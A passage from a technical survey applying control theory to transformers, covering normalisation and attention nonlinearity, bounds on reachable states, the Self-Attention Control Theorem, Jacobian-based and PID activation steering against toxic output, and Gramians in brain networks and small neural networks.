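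*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports a case where normalisation weakened an intervention. Steering vectors trained for layers 23 and 24 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, worked less well than those for neighbouring layers. Inserting the layer-24 vector after the normalisation step at the input of layer 25 recovered most of the lost performance. This locates the problem in the normalisation step, but the cause could be either the vector's small relative size or its alignment with x.

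Researchers often measure an intervention's strength relative to the length of the residual stream. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports each intervention as a fraction of the typical residual length at its layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) adds α|x|v to each activation x, where v has length one, so the strength scales with the activation's length. The input matrix in the state-space model is then |x|v, which varies with the state, so the linear formulas for reachable sets no longer apply directly.

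Increasing the strength has a limited effect. With x = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), strengths of 1, 10 and 100 give normalised vectors of (1, 1), (1.352, 0.416) and (1.413, 0.055), which approach the normalised steering vector, (1.414, 0). *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves the corresponding result for a whole transformer. As the strength of a nonzero vector added at every position increases, the logits converge to those that the normalised steering vector would give alone, whatever the prompt. In the paper's experiments on eleven language models, prediction error levelled off at large strengths, which is consistent with this result.

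In a linear system, doubling an input doubles its effect on the output. Here, varying the input's strength across its full range, from strongly negative to strongly positive, produces a bounded curve of logits whose two ends are the same for every prompt.

### Attention and superposition

If attention weights were constants, a head's output Σ_j w_ij v_j would be linear in the normalised vectors it reads. But the weights depend on those vectors through the queries and keys. Consider a head with two positions and one-dimensional queries, keys and values. The second position has query 1, key 0 and value 0, and the first has a key and a value that both equal an input s. The scores are s and 0, so the output at the second position is

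s e^s / (e^s + 1) = s / (1 + e^(−s))

The SiLU function violates superposition. It maps 1 to 0.731 and 2 to 1.762, but superposition would require the output for 2 to be twice the output for 1, which is 1.462. Superposition would also require the outputs for 1 and −1 to add up to the output for 0, which is 0, but they add up to 0.462.

A small change in the inputs affects the output in two ways. Let o be the output at a position, w_j its weight on position j, and δv_j and δs_j the changes in the value and the score. Differentiating the softmax gives

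δo = Σ_j w_j δv_j + Σ_j w_j (v_j − o) δs_j

The first sum is what a linear model with frozen attention weights would predict. The second comes from attention moving between positions, and it is zero if all the values are equal.

Both sums contain the factor w_j, so a position with almost no weight has almost no effect to first order. Suppose the first position in the two-position head has its value fixed at 1, and we can change only its key. At a score of −10 its weight is 0.00005, and small changes in the key barely change the output. Raising the score by 20 gives the position nearly all the weight. A Gramian computed at the original state would therefore show the key as a very weak input, even though a large intervention on it would determine the output.

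The dependence on queries also limits a convenient simplification. Dhor and Chen treat the attention output at one position as an outside input, which lets them write the rest of the layer as

x(l+1) = x(l) + u(l) + m(x(l) + u(l))

where m is normalisation followed by the MLP. If u(l) could be any vector, this system would be easy to analyse. In a trained model, however, the position's own query helps to determine u(l), so nobody can choose it independently of x(l). Nor can it take any value.

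### Bounded writes

Because a head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, it can't be longer than the longest of them. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) follows this bound through the attention and feedforward parts of each layer. For a network of fixed depth, this gives a single limit on the length of the hidden vectors for texts of any length.

Explicit versions of such bounds can be very loose. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) considers an attention layer with H heads and a residual path. If the coordinates of the N-dimensional inputs lie between −A and A, and B limits the size of the weights, the output coordinates stay below A + HABN and a change in the input grows by a factor of at most 6HA²B²N³. With A = B = 1, eight heads and 2,304 dimensions, that factor is about 590 billion.

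Normalisation leads to a more useful statement about steering. Every sublayer reads vectors of length at most √d, apart from the learned factors, so there is a limit to what it can write, however large the stream has become. Let M be the sum of these limits over all sublayers. If a researcher adds vectors u(0), …, u(L−1) at the last position, then

|x(L) − x(0) − Σ u(l)| ≤ M

The network's own layers can move the final vector at most a distance M from the sum of the starting vector and the additions. If the researcher adds the same direction r at every layer, with any strengths, every reachable final state lies within M of a single line. With one direction for each of 26 layers, the reachable set can curve, but it stays within M of a flat space of at most 26 dimensions. These limits also apply to feedback control, because the bound holds for any choice of strengths.

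Without added vectors, x(0) is one of finitely many token embeddings, so the final vector lies within M of one of them. No prompt, however long, can move the residual stream outside this region. The same holds in models that also add a position vector at the start, if those vectors come from a finite list. Adding arbitrary vectors can still move the stream anywhere.

### The causal mask and the growing state

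The causal mask makes the Jacobian over all positions block-triangular, so an addition to the activations at one position cannot affect earlier positions. Kalman's decomposition of the linearised system therefore places those earlier positions in the uncontrollable part for that input.

The mask does not break linearity. A linear system whose matrices have the same zero blocks fails the controllability test for the same reason.

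The mask and the depth of the network also limit what we can observe in the next-token logits. A change at an earlier position is visible only if attention in some later layer carries it to the last position. No attention follows the last layer, so the final vectors at earlier positions don't affect these logits. In a 1,000-token prompt, that is 999 of the final vectors, which are used only to predict the token after their own position.

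Generation adds a further difficulty, which *What's the Magic Word?* calls "shift-and-grow" dynamics. Every new token enlarges the state, so Kalman's tests have no fixed n. The growth also dilutes the influence of any one position. Normalised queries and keys keep every score between −S and S, for some number S that the weights determine. A single position's weight among n positions is therefore at most

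e^S / (e^S + (n − 1) e^(−S))

With S = 5, this limit is 96% for 1,000 positions and 2% for a million. If someone controls a fixed number of tokens, their influence on a head eventually fades as the rest of the context grows.

### The Self-Attention Control Theorem

*What's the Magic Word?* uses this competition between controlled and uncontrolled tokens to derive a test for unreachable outputs. The test applies to one attention head that reads k vectors chosen by a controller, followed by m imposed vectors that the controller cannot change. The chosen vectors have length at most M_u and the imposed ones at most M_x. The goal is for the head to produce a particular output, y*_i, at each imposed position i.

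Let z_i be the head's output at position i when only the imposed vectors are present, and let z_i,⊥ be its component at right angles to y*_i. The theorem states that the target is unreachable if, for any i,

|z_i,⊥| > k γ_i, with γ_i = (e^α / g_i) σ_v M_u

Here σ_v is the largest singular value of the value matrix, and g_i is the sum of exp(score) over all imposed vectors, with the query taken from position i. The number α is an upper limit on the score between an imposed query and a chosen key:

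α = σ_q σ_k M_u M_x / √d_k

where σ_q and σ_k are the largest singular values of the query and key matrices and d_k is the length of a key.

The proof separates the output into what comes from imposed vectors and what comes from chosen ones. Let D be the sum of exp(score) over the chosen vectors. The softmax now divides by g_i + D instead of g_i, so the imposed part shrinks from z_i to g_i z_i/(g_i + D) but keeps its direction. The chosen part is at most D σ_v M_u/(g_i + D) long. To hit the target, the chosen part has to cancel the sideways component of the imposed part, which requires

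g_i |z_i,⊥| ≤ D σ_v M_u

Since D is at most k e^α, the cancellation is impossible when the theorem's inequality holds.

Suppose there are 100 imposed vectors, all with a score of zero, so that g_i = 100. If α = 1 and σ_v M_u = 1, each chosen vector adds about 0.027 to the threshold. If z_i,⊥ has length 0.5, no choice of 18 or fewer vectors can produce the target. With 19, the inequality fails and the theorem no longer rules the target out. A target that isn't ruled out may still be unreachable, for example because it is longer than any of the value vectors.

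The inequality also shows that a larger g_i lowers the threshold and rules out more targets, as expected when imposed tokens attract more attention. The paper's appendix suggests instead that a larger g_i may make targets easier to reach, but this does not follow from the theorem.

The exponential factor severely limits the test at realistic sizes. With d = 2,304, normalised vectors have length 48. If keys have 256 entries and the largest singular values of the query and key matrices are one, then α = 48 × 48/16 = 144, and e^α is about 3.5 × 10^62. The sideways component z_i,⊥ cannot be longer than σ_v M_x, so with M_u = M_x the inequality can hold only if g_i exceeds k e^α. For 1,000 imposed vectors and 10 chosen ones, at least one imposed score would have to be above 139, or 97% of the largest value the bound allows. A query and a key would have to line up almost perfectly with the directions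 the matrices stretch most, so the theorem will rarely exclude anything in a head of this kind. According to the paper, the bound is loose when a few singular values are much larger than the others.

Some of the theorem's simplifications are easy to remove. The theorem omits the causal mask, but its argument still works with one if the chosen vectors come first, in which case g_i sums only over the imposed vectors up to position i. For a single layer, the residual path adds a known vector at each imposed position, so one can subtract that vector from the target before applying the test.

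A second layer is much harder to analyse. By then the vectors at the imposed positions depend partly on the controller's input, so they are no longer fixed, and the split between imposed and chosen parts no longer holds. The MLP between the attention layers adds another nonlinear step. The paper leaves the extension to whole transformer blocks as an open problem. Its prompt experiments use complete language models, but they do not rely on the theorem.

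### Later work on whole blocks

Several later papers apply the language of controllability to larger parts of a transformer but change what the controller may choose. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) examines whether changing a block's weights can reproduce the effect of some context. It proves what it calls input and output controllability for components of the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT-2 families, among others. Output controllability fails if the block ends in RMSNorm without learned factors, because all outputs then lie on one sphere and no change in the weights can reproduce a shift that alters the output's length.

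Other papers treat whole layers as controls. *Generic controllability of equivariant systems and applications to particle systems* (2024) shows that almost any choice (in a topological sense) of two or more "generalized self-attention layers" is enough for universal interpolation, meaning that some sequence of those layers takes given inputs to given targets. Its definition of these layers covers far more maps than the attention layers in use. *Reachability and asymptotics of Gaussian Transformer dynamics* (2026) studies an idealised model in which the tokens follow a normal distribution, so the state reduces to a mean and a covariance. Even in this model, the nonlinearity of attention makes classical geometric control methods harder to use.

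*Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi, 2026) treats the feedforward weights as the controls. In its model, a very large number of tokens move on a sphere, and attention pulls them into a cluster. Clustering would hurt observability in a real network, because small differences between nearly equal vectors are hard to recover from later outputs. When the feedforward weights are chosen to minimise a training loss plus a penalty on their size, the tokens stay clustered through the middle layers, but the feedforward part can move them out of the cluster near the end. The model uses the same symmetric attention matrix at every depth and adds random noise, so it describes a possible tendency of transformers rather than any particular trained one.

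None of these results shows what a controller can reach through its inputs when the weights are fixed, which is the subject of the Self-Attention Control Theorem. The bound M on the combined writes does apply to a whole stack, but it is cruder because it only limits how far the layers can move a vector and doesn't identify which states within that distance are reachable.

The table lists the premise of linear theory that each component breaks, if any, and what remains usable.

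| Component | Linear premise it breaks | What remains usable |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling in RMSNorm and LayerNorm | Superposition, since doubling a vector changes nothing | The Jacobian along a given run, with one direction missing |
| Mean subtraction in LayerNorm | None | Kalman's decomposition, with the all-ones direction permanently hidden |
| Softmax weights | Superposition, since the weights depend on the state | The Jacobian along a given run, for small changes in attention |
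| Averaging of normalised value vectors | Unlimited response to large inputs | The bound M on the combined writes |
| Causal mask | None | Rank tests, which earlier positions fail for inputs at later ones |
| Growing context | A fixed number of state coordinates | Tests on a single forward pass, or on a window of fixed length |

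## How close transformer layers are to linear

The Jacobians of a transformer's layers along a given run define a linear time-varying system, for which the linear theorems hold exactly. The theorems hold approximately for the transformer itself only if the Jacobians predict well how its layers respond to changes. People use "locally linear" for three different properties, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

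The weakest property is differentiability, which means that a layer has a Jacobian. Softmax, SiLU and RMSNorm with its small constant are smooth, so layers built from them have a Jacobian everywhere. The Jacobian's predictions are therefore accurate for small enough changes, but differentiability alone doesn't determine how small the changes have to be.

A stronger property is that the linear approximation holds over a useful distance, which we can calculate for RMSNorm. Suppose we add a vector at right angles to the residual vector x. The error in the Jacobian's prediction is 5% of the predicted change if the added vector is a tenth as long as x, 41% if it is as long as x, and 62% if it is twice as long. The useful distance is therefore proportional to the length of x, at least for normalisation.

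The third property is that a layer's Jacobian is similar across prompts, so one set of matrices can serve for all of them. If the Jacobian is constant along the line between two states, the linear approximation between them is exact. Similar Jacobians at a few sampled states are weaker evidence that the approximation is accurate, because the Jacobian can change between those states. For example, x + sin(2πx) has a slope of 7.28 at every whole number. Extrapolating from 0 with that slope gives 3.64 at x = 0.5, where the function's value is 0.5.

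### An exact linear map for a single input

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, constructs a linear map that reproduces a language model's output almost exactly. Golden freezes three things at the values they take for a given text: the divisor in each normalisation, the attention weights and the nonlinear factor in each MLP. In models whose linear maps have no added constants, everything that remains is linear in the token embeddings x_i, so the final vector is

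y = Σ J_i⁺ x_i

Golden calls the matrices J_i⁺ the detached Jacobian. For the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in the comparison, the relative error was about one part in a million at 32-bit precision.

The detached Jacobian does not describe how the output responds to a change in the input. For example, SiLU at x = 2 is 1.762, which is 0.881 times x. Freezing that factor gives the linear function 0.881x, which is exact at 2 but gives 1.850 at 2.1, where the true value is 1.871. The ordinary derivative at 2 is 1.091, and it predicts the value at 2.1 correctly to three decimal places. But multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18 instead of the actual output, 1.762. Golden reports both effects for whole models. The detached Jacobian is accurate only at the exact input used to compute it, and it differs for every text.

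Controllability and observability concern responses to changes, so they require the ordinary Jacobian. The detached Jacobian would give wrong ranks. With the divisor frozen, RMSNorm's Jacobian has rank d instead of d − 1, so a rank test could wrongly indicate that the length of the final residual vector can be determined from the logits.

Golden also finds that a few singular values dominate each J_i⁺. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", many of the corresponding directions match tokens such as "bridge" and "Marin". This helps explain how the model builds one particular output, but it doesn't show how many directions of change would reach that output.

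### One linear model for all prompts

The steering method of Skifstad and colleagues uses ordinary Jacobians and relies on their being similar across prompts. Computing new Jacobians for every generated token would be too slow, so the researchers compute one per layer in advance. They average the last position's activations over a set of prompts that show the desired trait, which gives a vector x̄(l) for each layer, and take the Jacobian A(l) of the layer at that average. The linear model is

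δx(l+1) ≈ A(l) δx(l) + δu(l)

where δx(l) is the deviation from x̄(l). With B = I, controllability is trivial, so the Jacobians matter only for choosing efficient additions. The linear quadratic regulator works backwards from the last layer to compute its gain matrices, which then stay fixed for every prompt and every token.

To check whether this is reasonable, Skifstad and colleagues sampled 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared them in pairs. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into input directions v_i, output directions u_i and singular values σ_i, so that a change along v_i comes out along u_i, stretched by σ_i. The similarity score for two Jacobians W and X uses only the m largest singular values of each and the matching output directions:

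sim(W, X) = ‖(U_W Σ_W)ᵀ U_X Σ_X‖_* / (‖Σ_W‖_F ‖Σ_X‖_F)

The columns of U are the output directions, and Σ has the singular values on its diagonal. The norm in the numerator is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and each norm in the denominator is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. The score ranges from 0, when the leading output directions of W are all at right angles to those of X, to 1, when they coincide and have the same relative strengths.

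For arbitrary prompts, the scores reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers and were lower in the middle layers. For prompts about a single concept, such as clouds, the scores were more even across layers, at around 0.5 in the middle. The pattern was the same in Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B.

It is hard to tell from these scores how accurate a linear model would be. The score ignores the input directions v_i, so two matrices can have a score of 1 and still map the same change to completely different outputs. If W has the rows (10, 0) and (0, 1) and X has the rows (0, 10) and (1, 0), the score is 1, but W maps the change (1, 0) to (10, 0) and X maps it to (0, 1). Multiplying one of the matrices by ten also leaves the score unchanged.

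The score can also be too low. The matrices diag(1.02, 1.01) and diag(1.01, 1.02) are almost equal, but with m = 1 they score 0 because their leading directions are at right angles. This could happen in a layer that adds little to the residual stream, because its Jacobian is close to the identity. It is less of a concern in Gemma-2-2B, where a few singular values are clearly larger than the rest.

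### The tracking-error bound

Skifstad and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the steered activations can stray from the averages x̄(l). Two things disturb the linear model. One is that the averages are not themselves a run of the network, so there is a gap ε(l) between x̄(l+1) and what layer l produces from x̄(l). The other is the layer's curvature. The theorem assumes that each layer is twice continuously differentiable and that the error of its linear approximation is at most ½L_l|δx|² for some constant L_l. If the controller adds −K(l)δx(l), then

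|δx(l)| ≤ ‖Φ̂(l, 0)‖ |δx(0)| + Σ ‖Φ̂(l, i+1)‖ (|ε(i)| + ½L_i |δx(i)|²)

where i runs from 0 to l − 1, and Φ̂ is the product of the matrices A − K of the layers in between.

The squared term makes the bound useful only when the deviation is small enough. Suppose the state is a single number, A − K is 0.5, L is 1 and the gaps are zero. A deviation of 0.5 is then at most 0.375 at the next layer, but the bound allows a deviation of 2 to grow to 3. The bound shrinks from layer to layer only if the deviation starts below 1.

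The researchers estimated the constants L_l for Gemma-2-2B by running the controller on random prompts and taking the largest value observed at each layer. In ten runs, the deviations stayed below the resulting bound at every layer. Since the constants come from samples, the bound is not guaranteed to hold for other prompts. In a harder test, they steered a Japanese prompt towards the activations of a prompt about code. The linearisation errors grew and the bound became looser, but tracking remained stable.

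### Steering results and what they imply

To test the method, Skifstad and colleagues had language models continue 1,000 prompts from a dataset that tends to provoke toxic text, and repeated this five times. They used a classifier to count the toxic continuations. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when the text is less predictable to another language model and often indicates less fluent writing. For comparison, they steered towards the same targets with a PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller, which reacts to the current error, the sum of past errors and the latest change in the error, and needs no Jacobians.

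| Model | Toxic, unsteered | Toxic, PID | Toxic, linear quadratic regulator | Perplexity, unsteered | Perplexity, PID | Perplexity, linear quadratic regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% | 0.80% | 0.18% | 8.95 | 11.68 | 12.26 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40% | 0.66% | 0.12% | 8.96 | 375.94 | 22.35 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% | 0.66% | 0.12% | 6.74 | 8.10 | 8.35 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% | 0.60% | 0.12% | 8.30 | 8.17 | 9.01 |
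| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.64% | 2.32% | 1.12% | 7.65 | 6.66 | 7.89 |

The regulator reduced toxicity the most in all five models, but it also raised perplexity. In Gemma-2-2B, toxicity fell by a factor of 23 and perplexity rose by 37%. Perplexity rose much less in Llama-3.1-70B and much more in Qwen-2.5-3B.

A separate comparison suggests that the Jacobians help mainly when steering is strong. On a set of highly toxic prompts, unsteered Gemma-2-2B gave toxic continuations 33% of the time. At a moderate target strength (λ = 1), the PID controller reduced this to 4.5% and the regulator only to 12.4%. At twice that strength, PID eliminated toxicity but made the text incoherent, and the share of distinct words fell from 19% to 6%. The regulator reduced toxicity to 2.4% with no loss of variety. However, the same λ doesn't steer equally strongly with both controllers, because the regulator trades some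 closeness to the target for smaller additions.

Nguyen and colleagues had earlier proposed a PID method that computes its steering vectors in advance from average activations. They analyse it with a linear model that allows Jacobians to differ between prompts. Let e(l) be the average difference between the activations for the desired and undesired prompts. To first order,

e(l+1) = Ā(l) (e(l) − u(l)) + w(l)

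where Ā(l) is the mean Jacobian over prompts and w(l) is a disturbance that collects the differences between them. For example, if two prompts have Jacobians of 1.2 and 0.8 and errors of 3 and 1, the mean Jacobian times the mean error is 2. The true average at the next layer is 2.2, so w is 0.2.

A purely proportional controller cannot fully cancel a constant disturbance. If Ā is 1, the disturbance w is 0.1 and the controller cancels half the error at each layer, the error settles at 0.2. An integral term keeps growing until it offsets the disturbance, and a derivative term limits the resulting overshoot. Because the control input u(l) is added before the layer, it can cancel only the part of w(l) that Ā(l) can produce.

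In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, PID steering reduced toxicity in Gemma-2-2B from 4.17% to 0.51%. The proportional version alone reduced it to 0.68%. When Skifstad and colleagues applied PID steering to Qwen-2.5-14B, it did not reduce toxicity; 3.52% of outputs were toxic, compared with 3.26% without steering. The method never computes a Jacobian, so its successes and failures provide little evidence about how accurate the linear model is.

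Successful feedback control is generally weak evidence that layers are linear, because feedback corrects for errors in the controller's model of them. Suppose that a layer multiplies every deviation by 1.3 but the controller's model uses a factor of 0.9. The controller subtracts 0.9 times the deviation, which leaves 0.4 times the original. After five of these layers, about 1% of the deviation remains. The deviation also shrinks when the layers are nonlinear, as long as each layer multiplies it by a factor between 0 and 1.8, even if that factor varies with the state.

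Without feedback, the same modelling error leads the model to predict that a deviation will shrink to 59% of its original size over five layers, when it actually grows to 371%. Rank tests and Gramians multiply Jacobians in the same way, with no feedback to correct the result. Toxicity steering also targets only one feature per layer, so its success provides little evidence about the other 2,303 directions in Gemma-2-2B.

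### Directions that reverse the intended effect

In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) report results that seem to count against a linear model being useful. They study a loss ℓ, which is low when the model gives a high probability to a chosen token, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. They calculate H, the matrix of ℓ's second derivatives with respect to the steering vector. The "sharp" directions, along which ℓ curves most, are the eigenvectors of H whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value.

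The study tested four behaviours at three layers in each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, for 36 conditions in total. In each condition, the researchers took an ordinary difference-of-means steering vector, kept only its component in the 15 sharpest directions and steered with that. In every condition, the effect went the wrong way for 53% to 100% of inputs.

These moves were not small, however, because Azizi and colleagues rescaled the sharp component before using it. That component usually has only 1–5% of the steering vector's squared length. If they restored the original length, a component with 2.6% of the squared length became about six times longer. Random directions also went the wrong way for 60–86% of inputs in most conditions. This may be partly because the measure, as written, subtracts the probability of an opposing token from that of the target token in the steered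 model, without comparing the result with the unsteered model.

A perfectly linear network could also show such reversals. Suppose a steering vector changes a target logit by its first coordinate minus twice its second. The vector (1, 0.2) then raises the logit by 0.6, but its second component alone lowers it by 0.4, or by 2.04 if rescaled to the length of the whole vector.

Nor does strong curvature of the loss require curved layers. Azizi and colleagues show that H is the average over prompts of

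α² [Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J + Σ_j (∂ℓ/∂z_j) ∇²g_j]

Here α is the steering strength, p contains the next-token probabilities, z_j is the j-th logit, g_j is the function that computes it from the steered layer's activations, and J is the Jacobian of these functions. The first term comes from the softmax and the logarithm in the loss and would be present even if all the layers were linear. Only the second term contains the curvature of the layers, and according to the paper, the first term usually dominates.

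The paper attributes the reversals to J varying erratically between inputs. This explanation and the similarity that Skifstad and colleagues found could both be right, because their scores compare single layers, while J combines all the layers after the steered one, and small differences can accumulate. If each of 26 Jacobians is off by 1% of its norm, the error in their product can reach 30% of the product of their norms. The reversals are only indirect evidence that J varies, since they have other possible explanations.

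*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how narrow the range of useful steering strengths can be. The researchers generated 1.4 million steered texts using three small models, 150 concepts and 50 prompts. As the strength increased, the success rate first rose and then fell, because weak steering did not produce the concept and strong steering made the answers incoherent. Overall success rates were between 11% and 23%, depending on the model and the method. The workable range varied greatly between concepts and somewhat less between prompts.

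This range does not measure how far the layers stay nearly linear, because even in a linear network a large enough steering vector would outweigh the prompt's contribution to the logits. A more direct test of linearity would add vectors of increasing length during a run, without feedback, and compare the change in the final residual vector with the change the Jacobians predict.

### The accuracy that rank tests need

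The similarity scores describe the strongest directions, but a rank test depends on the weakest one. Let J now be the Jacobian of the final state with respect to all the inputs, and let σ be the smallest of its n singular values, where n is the number of state coordinates. If the linear model gives J + E instead of J, the rank of J + E is certain to match that of J only if the norm of the error E is below σ. For J = diag(10, 0.01), an error of 0.01, a thousandth of the largest singular value, can reduce the rank from two to one without changing the leading direction.

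Full rank also guarantees less in a nonlinear system. Suppose that J changes by at most L for each unit of change in the inputs. By Kantorovich's theorem on Newton's method, the inputs can then produce every final state within a distance of

σ² / (2L)

of the current one. In a linear system L is zero, so there is no limit. For the function u² at u = 1, as in the earlier squared system, both the slope and L are 2, which gives exactly the distance of 1 by which the output can fall. Because σ appears squared, a system whose weakest direction responds a tenth as strongly has a guaranteed distance a hundred times smaller.

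The scores from Skifstad and colleagues do not determine σ, and their constants L_l describe single layers rather than the whole forward pass. Linear results are easier to justify for a single feature. If the target is one reading v · x(L), the Jacobian has one row, and σ is the length of that row. Someone can choose a steering vector that makes the relevant response large, but full control of the state depends on the direction that responds least.

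## Measuring how strongly state directions are driven and read

A system can easily pass a rank test even when some state directions barely respond to its inputs. With a single input, the determinant of Kalman's controllability matrix is a polynomial in the entries of A and B, and a polynomial is either zero everywhere or nonzero almost everywhere. From this, Menara, Gu and colleagues (2017) conclude in *On Structural Controllability of Symmetric (Brain) Networks* that if any choice of connection weights makes a network controllable, almost every choice does. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence about any particular network. Gramians measure how much input it takes to move the state in a given direction and how strongly that direction affects the outputs.

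A dispute about the human brain shows how much controllability in theory can differ from controllability in practice. In *Controllability of structural brain networks*, Gu, Pasqualetti and colleagues (2015) built linear models of 234 brain regions from scans of eight adults and asked whether an input to a single region could drive the whole network. The smallest eigenvalues of the controllability Gramian averaged 2.5 × 10⁻²³, while the largest were at least 1. They concluded that the brain is theoretically controllable from one region but extremely hard to control in practice. In *Warnings and Caveats in Brain Controllability*, Tu, Rocha and colleagues (2017) replied that this average is not significantly different from zero, since the standard deviation was 4.8 × 10⁻²³, and that an eigenvalue this small would mean a control energy of about 10²³. In four other datasets, they needed inputs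 to roughly a sixth to a quarter of the regions. Menara and colleagues countered that almost all connection weights make their brain networks controllable from any one region. In *Brain Controllability*, Suweis, Tu and colleagues (2019) answered that only practical controllability matters, and that such large inputs would leave the range in which a linear model is valid. The argument about weights is a good reason to think the networks pass the rank test, but it gives no reason to expect that anyone could steer a brain through one region.

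Computing the smallest eigenvalue doesn't settle such a question either, because double-precision arithmetic has a relative rounding error of about 10⁻¹⁶. If the largest eigenvalue is 1, an ordinary computation cannot reliably determine even the sign of an eigenvalue of 10⁻²³. *Networkcontrology* (2015) therefore counts a system as controllable in practice only if every singular value of its Gramian exceeds a numerical threshold. *Controllability Analysis of Functional Brain Networks* (2020) reports smallest eigenvalues between 10⁻⁵² and 10⁻⁴² and still calls the system controllable from every region, though it adds that the energy required may be biologically infeasible.

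Sun and Motter (2013), in *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, found that numerical control of linear networks fails when the Gramian is nearly singular, even if Kalman's matrix is well-conditioned. More precise arithmetic usually isn't enough to prevent this failure, but the success rate jumped from zero to nearly one as they added inputs.

Another remedy is to control less of the state. *Low-dimensional controllability of brain networks* (Ben Messaoud, Le Du and colleagues, 2023) projects the state of a 214-region brain model onto a few components derived from the network's connections. By the smallest-eigenvalue measure, single regions failed to control the full state, but every region could control a projection onto about five components. In simulations on artificial networks, using fewer components made control of the projection more precise but left the full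 state further from its target.

### Gramians estimated from runs

A Gramian computed from Jacobians describes small changes around one run of a nonlinear system. *A subspace approach to balanced truncation for model reduction of nonlinear control systems* (Lall, Marsden and Glavaski, 2002) instead uses data from simulations or experiments to compute matrices called empirical Gramians. *Empirical balanced truncation of nonlinear systems* (Condon and Ivanov) gives the exact definitions in continuous time, and the discrete-time version is similar.

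To estimate the controllability Gramian, one applies a single pulse of size c along one input direction and records the states x(k) that follow. The run contributes

(1/c²) Σ_k (x(k) − x̄)(x(k) − x̄)ᵀ

where x̄ is a reference state, such as the average over the run. One adds up the contributions for all input directions, then averages over several pulse sizes and several rotated sets of directions.

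The observability Gramian is computed from runs without input, one for each coordinate, with the starting state displaced by c along that coordinate. The entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the output deviations from the i-th and j-th runs, summed over time and divided by c². This Gramian, too, is averaged over sizes and rotations.

In a stable linear system, empirical Gramians equal the ordinary Gramians, as Himpe (2016) notes in *emgr*, which describes software for computing them. The response to a pulse of size c is then proportional to c, so dividing by c² removes the dependence on size. For nonlinear systems, Singh and Hahn find in *On the Use of Empirical Gramians for Controllability and Observability Analysis* that empirical Gramians can represent a whole operating region more accurately than linear Gramians and are easier to interpret than matrices built from Lie algebras.

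For the cubic system from earlier, with x_1(k+1) = u(k) and x_2(k+1) = x_2(k) + x_1(k)³, the linearisation at zero misses the input's effect on x_2. The empirical Gramian detects this effect, but how strong the effect appears depends on the size of the pulses. A pulse of size c from zero gives the states (c, 0) and then (0, c³). If zero is the reference state, the empirical Gramian over these two steps is diag(1, c⁴). The second entry is 0.0001 for a pulse of 0.1 and 16 for a pulse of 2.

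Replacing the cube with a square gives the Gramian diag(1, c²). With pulses of size 1, both systems have the identity matrix as their Gramian, although the system with the cube is controllable and the one with the square can never lower x_2. Multiplying deviations together discards their sign, so an empirical Gramian can't show that the state can move only one way along a direction. Full rank therefore corresponds more closely to accessibility than to controllability. *Empirical Differential Gramians for Nonlinear Model Reduction* (2019) studies this relation for a variant of the method, linking positive definite Gramians to local accessibility and local observability.

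Condon and Ivanov also point out that the controllability definition does not give the standard Gramian for linear time-varying systems. When the matrices are constant, a late pulse has the same effect as an early one after the same number of steps, so applying pulses at the start is enough. In a transformer, a vector added at layer 3 passes through different layers from one added at layer 20, so one has to add pulses at each layer in turn and record the final state. For small pulses, this gives JJᵀ, the controllability Gramian of the linearised run.

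The choice of Gramian definition can greatly affect the accuracy of a reduced model. Condon and Ivanov reduced a model of a 30-node electrical circuit to three coordinates. The error was 0.075 with the original empirical Gramians, 0.026 with Gramians from the linear part alone, and 0.00005 with their own definition. They measured the last error against the circuit model itself and the other two against an approximation of it. When they used only one pulse size with the original definition, some sizes produced an unstable reduced model.

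### Hankel singular values at a single input

Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, applies Gramians to small feedforward networks. Moon stacks the activations of all hidden layers into one vector h and linearises the network around a chosen input:

δh = B δx, δy = C δh

Here B is the Jacobian of all hidden activations with respect to the network's input x. The matrix C contains the derivatives of the output y with respect to the last hidden layer and has zeros for every earlier layer. The whole vector h responds to the input at once, with no step from one state to the next, so Moon sets A = 0. The Gramians are then W = BBᵀ and Q = CᵀC.

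These choices determine the Hankel singular values. The nonzero eigenvalues of a product XY are the same as those of YX. Taking X = B and Y = BᵀCᵀC, the nonzero eigenvalues of WQ = BBᵀCᵀC are those of

BᵀCᵀCB = (CB)ᵀ(CB)

The nonzero Hankel singular values are therefore the nonzero singular values of CB. By the chain rule, CB is the Jacobian of the network's output with respect to its input, which a researcher can compute without considering any hidden layer. So two networks that compute the same function have the same nonzero Hankel singular values at every input, however much their hidden layers differ.

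Moon's first example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output. At an input of 0.5, B is (0.740, −0.238, 0.464, 0.073) and C is (0, 0, 0.689, −0.438). The product CB is 0.288, which is also the only nonzero Hankel singular value Moon reports.

Moon then takes the eigenvector of WQ that belongs to this value and ranks the neurons by their squared entries multiplied by the singular value. With one input, that eigenvector is B scaled to length one, so the ranking depends only on how strongly the input drives each neuron, and C affects only the overall scale.

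The table compares this ranking with the full derivatives of the output, which include the effects of first-layer neurons through the second layer. These derivatives follow from the weights Moon gives.

| Neuron | Response to the input | Entry in Moon's C | Moon's importance score | Full derivative of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, first | 0.740 | 0 | 0.191 | 0.270 |
| Layer 1, second | −0.238 | 0 | 0.020 | −0.370 |
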